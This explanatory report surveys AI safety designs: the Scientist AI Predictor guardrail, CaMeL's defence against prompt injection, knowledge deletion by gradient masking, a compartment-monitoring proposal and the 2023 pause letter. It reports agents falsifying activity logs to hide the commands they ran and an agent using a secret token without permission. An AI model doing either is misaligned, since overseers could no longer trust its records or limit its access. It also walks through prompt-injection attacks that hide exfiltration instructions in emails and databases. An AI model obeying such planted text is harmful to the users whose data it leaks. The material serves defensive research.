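A guardrail built on the Predictor would check such a command before it ran. The scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the command is to cause a specified harm, such as another customer losing a place, and block the command if the probability exceeded a threshold.

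A threshold that sounds strict can permit a lot of harm. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and every one sits at a limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of harms is

10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 a day.

Most actions would normally be well below the threshold. Suppose that out of 10,000 actions, 9,000 each have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm, 900 have a 1 in 100,000 chance, 90 have a 1 in 12,500 chance, and 10 have a 1 in 100 chance. If the Predictor estimates all these risks correctly, different thresholds would have the following effects.

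| Threshold | Actions blocked per day | Average time between harms |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 0 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 58 days |
| 1 in 50,000 | 100 | 101 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 3 years |

The loosest threshold blocks only 100 actions for each harm it prevents. Tightening the threshold from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1 million blocks another 100,000 actions for each further harm prevented. That would be absurd for saving someone's place in a gym class, but reasonable for preventing a power cut in a large city.

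The 2026 paper compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the guardrail blocks an action if

ln(odds of harm if it goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if it is withheld) ≥ *α*.

With *α* at 0.69, the guardrail blocks any action that at least doubles the odds of harm. This avoids blaming an agent for dangers that were already there, but it also means that a fixed *α* permits much larger increases in risk in situations that are already dangerous. An action can add at most about 1 in 10,000 to a background risk of 1 in 10,000, but it can raise a background risk of 10% to 18%.

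Bengio and colleagues recognise that many small permitted risks can add up, and they mention a risk budget for the whole period of use as one remedy. A budget of 1 in 100 for a year, split equally over 3.65 million actions, would allow each action a risk of 1 in 365 million. The guardrail also depends on it being safe to withhold an action. Where it isn't, the system needs a safer backup action.

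### The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare

The guardrail would be useless if the Predictor deliberately underestimated harm. The 2026 paper's central theorem is about the chance that training accidentally produces such a Predictor.

Bengio and colleagues choose a harmful event, such as an AI system escaping human oversight. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their argument covers events that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly in a consistent pattern, or by a very large amount.

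Let *r* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss. Let *m* be the most that training can multiply this share. Then, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *m* × *r*.

If *r* is one in a trillion and *m* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. With the same *r* and an *m* of a billion, the bound rises to one in a thousand. The proof is short, and the hard part is showing that *m* and *r* are small. The wider case for safety depends on several assumptions.

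| Assumption | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The records show who claimed what, and nobody selected them to cause harm | The posterior is a neutral target, so matching it does not mean adopting anyone's goals |
| Questions keep their ordinary meaning | An estimate of harm is about harm in the world, not about what people would say |
| The loss is zero only at the posterior, and training gets close to it | The Predictor's estimates are accurate |
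| The harm requires many coordinated errors | *r* is small |
| Training ignores the consequences of predictions | *m* is small, because nothing in training rewards a Predictor for being dangerous |
| The guardrail would be safe enough if it used the exact posterior | A Predictor that reached its target would be safe to use |

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small *r* might be with the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

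The paper stresses that the number is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the share could be far larger. A Predictor with one false belief, say that encouraging people to avoid their friends is harmless, might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, *r* could be close to 1 in 100. An appendix acknowledges that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises. Neither *r* nor *m* can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could show that *r* is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove that *r* is small.

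The theorem also defines danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If the data contain nothing about the solar panels on the island grid, a Predictor can match the posterior perfectly and still approve an action that causes a blackout. Scientist AI reduces the work of writing a world model by hand, but the model can still leave something out. Its guarantee is also weaker than a certificate from Guaranteed Safe AI, because it concerns how training is likely to turn out and does not prove anything about the particular Predictor somebody uses.

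### What LawZero has tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. LawZero's accompanying statement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and it proposes experiments to test them. For example, researchers could phrase the same question as being about a fact or about a claim somebody made, then check whether the Predictor treats the two differently. They could also rephrase or translate a question and see whether the answer changes.

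The one experimental study on LawZero's research page in late 2026 is about ordinary language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with between 8 billion and 32 billion weights while they processed one sentence of a text, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked each model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use similar disturbances during training, so a model might use them to tell that it is in training. The result is a further reason to doubt tests of conventional models, but not evidence that Scientist AI works.

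None of the work on that page trains a Predictor from scratch on records of who said what. So nobody has shown at scale that converting documents works, that training gets close enough to the posterior, or that the guardrail catches a capable agent's harmful actions while letting useful ones through.

### Building an agent around the Predictor

Anyone with access to the Predictor could write a short program that turns it into an agent. The program would list possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, record the result and repeat. The Predictor would remain honest, and its accuracy would make the agent more effective. A criminal could use such a program to choose the attack most likely to succeed.

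Bengio and his colleagues concede this in both papers. In 2025 they warned that "bad actors" could make such a conversion for military or economic purposes, and that preventing it would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails. The 2026 guarantee covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not misuse or the safety of agents built on top of it. LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions.

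The design still improves on a conventional agent when its users are honest. They write the goal into the scaffold, where others can read it, and can remove the scaffold without retraining the Predictor. A conventional agent may have goals from training that nobody wrote down. But a malicious user will not submit a scaffold for audit, so the most capable Predictors would need tight restrictions on access, much as Astra's most dangerous functions do.

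### Errors on rare questions

A guardrail needs accurate probabilities for rare events, where data are scarcest. To confirm that actions rated as having a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm are that safe, a tester would need to observe about 30,000 of them without any harm, by the 3/*n* rule. Such a trial is feasible for faulty software updates, but not for an AI system escaping human control.

Average accuracy can also hide dangerous errors. If only one training question in 100,000 concerned a serious harm, the Predictor could get every such question wrong with little effect on its average loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give these questions a minimum weight. They expect confident errors to become rarer as training continues, but they don't claim that any real Predictor will be free of them. An agent that tries thousands of plans could find a rare one whose danger the Predictor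 misses. The safety argument also doesn't cover questions designed to mislead the Predictor.

The network might also contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer helps if the knowledge can be put into words and the stated reasons determine the answer. Bengio and colleagues say it only partly solves the problem.

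### The cost of a system that does not act

LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the Predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. That doesn't show that a Predictor would be as useful as a conventional model that cost the same to train. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future. The 2026 paper argues that its data format loses none of the information in ordinary text, so a good Predictor could in principle also predict the next word. But that is little evidence of how much more training it would need to match a conventional model.

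Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That would require training on the scale of a frontier model. TRT World reports that LawZero started with $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports $40 million. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the larger version.

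Companies have little commercial reason to replace their agents with a system that only makes predictions. In a 2026 interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*, Bengio acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents because of the prospect of immediate profit. LawZero's nearer-term goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Adding a guardrail costs companies much less than replacing their agents. If checking an action takes as much computing as proposing it, checking every action doubles running costs, while checking only the riskiest 5% adds 5%.

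A guardrail protects only against the agents that use it. Suppose one stops 99% of harmful actions by the agents it covers, but covers only half of all agents, and the rest are equally dangerous on average. It then stops 49.5% of all harmful actions. Making it 99.9% effective would raise this to just under 50%, while extending it to three-quarters of agents would raise it to about 74%. Once a guardrail works reasonably well, rules that require its use could therefore do more good than further research. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues hope in the 2025 paper that a safer way to get AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits for the most dangerous systems.

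### Whether it fails when other methods fail

A guardrail is most valuable if it works when an agent's own training has failed. To study this, Dung and Mai considered which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail, relying on argument rather than experiments. Their results for Scientist AI differ sharply from those for reinforcement learning from human ratings, a standard part of current training.

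| Condition | Could defeat training on human ratings? | Could defeat Scientist AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay a high safety tax | No | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Unclear |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | Yes | No |
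| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | No |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | Yes | No |

Two other cheap techniques, which use ratings from AI systems or weaker supervisors, share nearly all the weaknesses of human ratings. Combining the three would therefore add less protection than it seems to, just as Astra's layers of safeguards add less if one trick can defeat them all.

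Scientist AI looks like a good complement to other approaches because its main weakness is its cost. The clearest failure it might share with them comes from extreme capability. Dung and Mai mark this entry as unclear in their table but count it in their discussion as a way for Scientist AI to fail. They say that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a chatbot without goals might manipulate people or help them do harm.

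The comparison is somewhat unfair to training on human ratings, because researchers have observed that method's flaws in real models, while Scientist AI's "No" for pretending to be aligned assumes that the design works. A system without goals has no reason to pretend, but it is uncertain whether training can produce one. The table shows that Scientist AI would fail for different reasons if it succeeded in removing agency, but not how likely it is to succeed.

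The independence also depends on how LawZero builds the system. The 2026 design starts from an untrained network, but Bengio and colleagues also suggest experiments that adapt an existing language model, which would be much cheaper. Such a model has already learned by imitating people, so it might have the tendencies that the design is supposed to avoid. If the guardrail and the agent came from the same language model, they could also share false beliefs, as the clinic's proposer and critic did. Companies could use an adapted model soonest, but it may add the least independent protection.

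Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to build Scientist AI than companies that fear falling behind. They also think that political influence over how AI develops could be very valuable, because most of the techniques they studied may fail if capabilities jump suddenly.

Even an independent Predictor can fail if it gets its information from the agent. Lu and Bengio report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that read such a record would correctly judge the displayed command to be safe but miss the one that ran. Lu and Bengio therefore place the Predictor inside a larger system with conventional controls, including a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions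 through a one-way channel. The monitor writes nothing to storage that the agent can reach, and it reports along a separate path.

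## What built-in separation costs in CaMeL and compartmentalised models

Nobody has built Scientist AI at scale, or Drexler's full set of services, so estimates of their safety tax are largely guesswork. Researchers have measured this tax for two simpler forms of separation. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates an AI agent's planning from the untrusted text the agent reads. Selective gradient masking confines knowledge of a dangerous field to a small part of a model, which developers can then delete.

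### Instructions hidden in data

When a language model works through somebody's email, it receives the user's request and the text of the emails as a single stream of words. An email that reads "delete all of my emails" may therefore have the same effect as a request from the user. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in one kind of text while safely ignoring them in another.

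Developers can train models to resist planted instructions, and Gray Swan's tests showed that Astra resists them better than Sol did. But training only makes failure less likely, and an attacker can keep trying, which is why Willison calls 99% a failing grade in security. CaMeL instead limits what an attacker can achieve even when a model follows the planted instructions.

### One email task from start to finish

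In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools such as a mail program, while the reader handles untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at DeepMind developed this idea into CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

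Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner writes a three-command program to fetch the email, have the reader extract the address, and send the reminder. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs it. Now suppose an attacker sent that email. In two hidden sentences, the attacker gives their own address as Bob's new one and asks the assistant to forward the user's tax records there.

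| Step | What happens | What the hostile email can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner turns the request into a program | Nothing, because the planner never sees the email |
| 2 | The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted | Only the text that the reader will see |
| 3 | The reader looks for Bob's address, and the interpreter tags the answer as untrusted too | The address |
| 4 | The interpreter checks the rule for sending email before it sends anything | Nothing, though the user may have to approve the address |

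The request for the tax records fails because the reader has no tools and the program contains no command to forward them. The false address is more dangerous because the program needs an address from the email. In Willison's original design, the reminder would have gone to the attacker, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out.

To prevent this, CaMeL's interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. Anything the program derives from the email inherits the email's tag. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy, a short piece of code that allows or denies the action. Here the policy might allow sending email only to trusted recipients. The attacker's address is not among them, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user to approve the email.

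### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the central property as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the program deletes a meeting when Bob has cancelled and reminds him otherwise, a forged cancellation will cause the agent to delete the meeting, but no email can add a bank transfer to the program.

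The guarantee does not cover whether what the reader reports is true. An attacker who cannot make the agent send a file might still get a false sentence into a summary, and the user might act on it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list this among several gaps. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is harmless, although someone could trick a user into pasting a hostile one. Information can also leak indirectly. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unread message, the page's owner can count the messages.

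Somebody also has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may start agreeing to everything. Tallam and Miller suggest letting most read-only actions through, asking for a quick confirmation when an action changes the user's own files, and requiring stronger checks when an action can't be undone.

The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter has no serious errors. Tallam and Miller recommend a machine-checked proof of this, which CaMeL did not have. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal check of the planner's program. CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident before you finish". CaMeLoT turns the program into a map of the states it could pass through, and a conventional tool called a model checker searches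 the map for violations.

Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, and the planner leaves this step out. CaMeL would block the plan only when it reached the disconnect command, possibly after a long, resource-intensive analysis. CaMeLoT finds the gap before the first command runs and returns the faulty path so that the planner can repair the program. To keep its map of the program's possible paths finite, CaMeLoT treats every loop as if the program could always either repeat it or leave it, however many times the real program would repeat it. The map can therefore include paths the program would never take, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

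### Secure agents in an insecure group

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate parts of a job to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when every agent in such a group uses it. They told a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants over Slack. A second agent could query the applicant database, and a third could send messages. They hid an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address.

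The hidden instruction did not affect the plans of the coordinator or the database agent. But the coordinator copied the summary into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats such requests as coming from its user, so it read the hidden instruction and added a command to email the data out. The researchers had switched off all policies because they were testing only whether untrusted data could change the plan.

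They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, any such group of two or more agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Drexler's services would face the same problem wherever one service writes instructions for another.

Multi-CaMeL, their solution, gives agents two channels. One carries written instructions, and the interpreter blocks any that depend on a tool's output. The other carries data in variables that the receiving planner can refer to by name but cannot read. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo, a standard collection of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Each figure in the table comes from 949 attacked tasks.

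| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in 949 runs without CaMeL. By the 3/*n* rule, this only shows that its failure rate is below about 0.3% for attacks like these, which is not enough to conclude that good models don't need CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large-scale test. CaMeL's protection of the plan does not depend on which attacks a benchmark contains.

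### The price in unfinished tasks

Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks. The revised version of DeepMind's paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, a loss of 7 percentage points. Other tests have found a much larger loss. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59.

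Much of CaMeL's performance loss comes from planning without seeing tool results. An ordinary agent can read a search result and then decide what to do with it. CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles the result before the search runs, so it needs a description of the result's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool's description to get reasonable performance. They regard this as a one-time job for each set of tools, but a company that skips it could lose far more performance.

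Even with good descriptions, CaMeL lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a collection of professional tasks that several agents carry out together, by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but with only 112 tasks per model, that difference is within the margin of error. The loss seems to shrink as models get better at writing programs, though five models are too few to establish a trend.

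CaMeL also takes more time and computing. Tallam and Miller estimate that it roughly doubles the number of calls to a model, and *ToolFence* (2026) attributes CaMeL's "substantial runtime overhead" partly to rewriting programs that fail. Willison points out that using a smaller, cheaper model as the reader can save some of this, since reading is easier than planning. He adds that the reader could run on the user's own computer, so the company that runs the planner need never see the user's emails.

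Whether the added security is worth the lost tasks depends on the job. Suppose CaMeL prevents an agent from completing 13 in every 100 tasks, one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and a tenth of those attacks would succeed without CaMeL. Over 10,000 tasks, the company would lose 1,300 to prevent one successful attack. That is worthwhile for an agent that can empty a bank account, but not for one that sorts newsletters. The case for CaMeL would be stronger if attackers learned that an unprotected agent was worth attacking and attacked more often.

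Some designers deliberately give up generality for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. Their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, because an attacker who hijacked a fully general agent could make it do anything.

### Knowledge that developers can delete

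CaMeL offers no protection against a user who wants help growing a dangerous virus, because it treats the user's request as trusted. Developers could prevent this kind of misuse by removing the relevant knowledge from the model. Shah and colleagues called that the ideal in 2025, but said it had so far been hard to achieve technically and might damage too many beneficial uses.

The obvious method is to filter the training data, which requires accurate labels on an enormous amount of text. One classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A developer who used it would discard more harmless documents than hazardous ones.

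*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to control where a network stores what it learns. Training adjusts a network's weights using a quantity called the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only chosen parts of the network.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called selective gradient masking. To isolate biology, they reserved a small part of each layer, including 64 of its 4,096 ordinary units. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, they switched off the reserved weights, which trained the rest of the network to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

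The method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights hold some knowledge of biology, unlabelled biology text tends to change those weights more than the others, so most of the new knowledge ends up in the weights that developers will delete.

To measure how much escapes, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million word pieces of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 pieces. The leakage was therefore

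965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

With a filter, the leakage would be 1, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest of these models, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label. Smaller models leaked more, so models larger than these may leak even less.

### What the deletion costs

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. They report the loss in performance as a compute penalty. A penalty of 5% means ordinary training could have reached the same performance with 5% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

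| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge | Word pieces needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Filter out biology and neighbouring subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because Shilov and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed, so the filtered models trained more on other subjects. They report the general knowledge penalty for gradient masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The last column shows how much text an attacker with the model's weights would need to restore the lost biology. Restoring it took only 13 million pieces of text after an established method of making a finished model forget, so that method removed the biology much less thoroughly.

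Masking removed the most biology but kept more medicine and chemistry than the stricter filter did. A 38% loss is still serious in subjects that many people want a model to know.

A developer could also keep two versions of the model, giving the complete one to approved biologists and the reduced one to everybody else. But under the settings that removed biology best, the complete model also learned it poorly, with an 85% penalty before any deletion. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, but deletion then produced a penalty of 88% instead of 99%. A developer therefore has to choose between a more useful complete version and a safer reduced one.

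The models in these experiments are orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models, and Wikipedia's biology articles are only a stand-in for weapons research. The models were too weak to test for dangerous capabilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured how well each one predicted text. Deletion also would not stop an attacker who pastes the missing information into a prompt.

Companies would also like to use the method on models they have already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many small networks called experts. The researchers move hazardous biology knowledge into new experts and then remove those experts. When they relied on gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge after the removal. Masking controls where new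 knowledge goes, but it does not erase what the original experts already contain. The full method did better but still needed further clean-up after the removal.

### A proposal to watch the compartments

Watts and Sokol's November 2026 proposal, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, suggests using similar compartments for monitoring. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, but this has become less dependable because Astra can do more without writing its reasoning out. Watts and Sokol want a signal that would be harder for a model to hide.

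Their design, CoMMCo, has three stages. A general "commander" network processes the input and sends it to one or more modules. Most work would go to a harmless general module, while separate modules would hold knowledge of dangerous fields such as virology or hacking. An "interpreter" network, which is trained, unlike CaMeL's interpreter, then produces the output. A monitor records which parts are active. Activity in the virology module alone might come from a student's question, but if the parts for deception and long-term planning are also active, the monitor could raise an alarm or switch off the virology module.

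Watts and Sokol report no experiments and acknowledge several problems. The commander makes the system more capable, but dangerous abilities could end up there and bypass the modules. A model might also do something dangerous by combining harmless chemistry with ordinary planning, without setting off an alarm. Reinforcement learning could gradually move abilities out of their compartments. The design might also need more weights in total, a lot of labelling, and changes to pretraining that companies may be unwilling to make.

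Watts and Sokol hope for a penalty of about 6%, based on Shilov and colleagues' result. This seems optimistic, because Shilov and colleagues isolated a single academic subject, while CoMMCo would also have to isolate strategic thinking and the ability to understand other people's beliefs. A model uses these in negotiation, teaching, fiction and much else, so the penalty could be closer to the 38% for subjects near biology. Watts and Sokol propose several experiments, including a comparison with an ordinary model, where they would count a performance gap below 10% as encouraging.

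### Turning compute into time

A company that worries about competitors will want to know how far a compute penalty would set it back. Let *p* be the extra compute a safer design needs to match an ordinary one, and let *G* be the factor by which the company's training compute grows each year. After *t* years, the company has *G*ᵗ times as much compute. It catches up when *G*ᵗ = 1 + *p*, so the delay is

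*t* = ln(1 + *p*) / ln(*G*).

If compute grows fivefold a year, needing 6% more compute means a delay of about 13 days. Shilov and colleagues express their penalty as a share of the larger compute total, so their 6% means 1/0.94 − 1, or 6.4%, more compute and a delay of about 14 days. Their 38% penalty for neighbouring subjects means 61% more compute and a delay of about 108 days in those subjects.

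The same penalty lasts longer when compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubled each year, the 14 days would become 33 and the 108 days about 250. A slowdown that applied to everyone would give companies more time to develop safer designs, but would also lengthen the lead of any competitor that refused to use them.

The formula does not apply directly to CaMeL, whose tax consists mainly of unfinished tasks. A rough equivalent is the time better models would take to make up the loss. If success on a set of tasks rose by 20 points a year, a loss of 13.4 points would put a company about eight months behind. That rate is invented, but CaMeL probably sets a company back much longer than a 6% compute penalty would. However, CaMeL's tax applies only to the jobs where a company uses it, while a change to pretraining affects everything the model does.

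### Why the guarantees are narrow

These drawbacks are tolerable partly because the designers chose boundaries that are fairly easy to draw. Software can record that a sentence came from an email without interpreting it, and a classifier can recognise most biology articles. Nobody knows how to draw such a boundary around harmful plans in general.

CaMeL protects the planner from outsiders, but it does not make the planner trustworthy. If a planner tried to use a secret token without permission, as Astra did in OpenAI's coding simulation, it could write that step into its program, and the interpreter would run it unless a policy forbade it. Policies give broader protection than the separation does because they can stop a prohibited action whoever suggested it, but people have to write them by hand and can only prohibit actions they have thought of.

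Deleting knowledge protects against the dangers of one field at a time. If a developer removed ten fields, each with a separate 6% compute penalty, an ordinary model could match the result with 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of the compute. That corresponds to a delay of about 140 days at fivefold annual growth. Nobody has measured how such penalties combine, and the total would be smaller if the fields overlapped.

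How much a performance penalty matters also depends on which fields are closely related to the dangerous one. For biology, these are medicine and chemistry, while for hacking the closest is ordinary programming, since finding a flaw in software requires much of the same knowledge as fixing it. Programming is also one of the main things companies sell frontier models for, so they would find a 38% penalty there far harder to accept than a 6% penalty on general knowledge.

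## The 2023 pause letter and the value of delay

The safer designs described so far need years more work, and frontier models keep improving in the meantime. In March 2023, a group of researchers and business leaders proposed that everyone stop building larger models for a while. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published their open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. FLI is a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

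### What the letter asked for

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

The pause would have stopped only the largest training runs. Companies could have kept selling their models and doing other research, which the signatories wanted to redirect towards making existing systems more reliable and easier to interpret. Laboratories and outside experts would have used the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditing. Governments would have set up AI regulators, begun tracking large pools of computing power and made developers liable for harm.

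In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the institute suggested a limit on training compute as a substitute for "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody could define exactly. It conceded that the whole programme would take longer than six months, but hoped a short pause would get competing companies to coordinate and would build political will for the rest. It also considered six months too short for other countries to catch up.

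The letter also set a much harder condition, that the new rules ensure systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". OpenAI could not offer that assurance for Astra three and a half years later, so a pause that lasted until developers met the condition would probably still be in force. People who signed the letter could have had either of two very different policies in mind, a six-month pause or a pause until someone demonstrates safety.

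The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). Bengio and Stuart Russell had also advised the FLI staff who wrote the text. Some early signatures were false, because the letter leaked before FLI was ready to verify names. The number of signatures later reached 31,810. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, did not sign. He explained in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none but that the letter asked for too little.

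No leading company paused. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to a stronger draft of the European AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to these, since GPT-4 had also alarmed many politicians. In September 2025, the institute published a new statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, with no fixed length, until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely, and strong public support. The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the letter.

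### Why waiting might reduce the danger

The argument for delay rests on three claims, though the letter does not set them out in this form. First, people can find some dangers only by studying systems close to the dangerous ones. FLI gives the example of a drug-discovery model that researchers showed in 2022 could also design biochemical weapons. Second, institutions take time to respond to such discoveries. Third, some mistakes cannot be undone.

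Suppose companies release a new generation of models every 12 months, and people need 18 months to discover what a generation can do and put protections in place. The protections then arrive six months after the next generation, which may be more dangerous. A single six-month pause would let them arrive in time. But the following generation would again come six months too early, unless people had used the pause to make their institutions faster.

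Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the size of the possible loss. If a catastrophe would cause a loss equal to 100 years of a new system's benefits, a one-year pause is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the loss equals only five years of benefits, the pause has to lower the probability by more than 20 points. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about whether the harm would be permanent and how much safer a year of work would make the next system.

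The first of the three claims is also a reason not to pause too early. If researchers can learn about a danger only from systems that come close to posing it, they may learn little about Astra from a year spent studying GPT-4.

### Grace's case for trying

Three months before the letter, Katja Grace made a fuller case for slowing down in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people who feared extinction from AI would attempt hugely ambitious technical projects but dismissed slowing down as too difficult. She counted many things as slowing down, including cutting funding, moving researchers to less risky work, and halting particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

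Her main evidence is that people often hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning. She and FLI both cite a group of biologists who stopped certain experiments on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. She adds that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

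The vaccine example shows that restraint can last for decades, but also that it can be a terrible mistake. Some of Grace's other evidence is less convincing. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is often weaker than people think. But penicillin was slow to develop because people neglected it, which isn't true of frontier AI.

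She also argues that coordination does not always require a formal agreement, let alone a world government. Scientists in different countries have mostly avoided cloning people because they have similar worries and would be disgraced if they did it. If leading developers came to believe that a particular system would probably kill them, they would have their own reasons not to build it.

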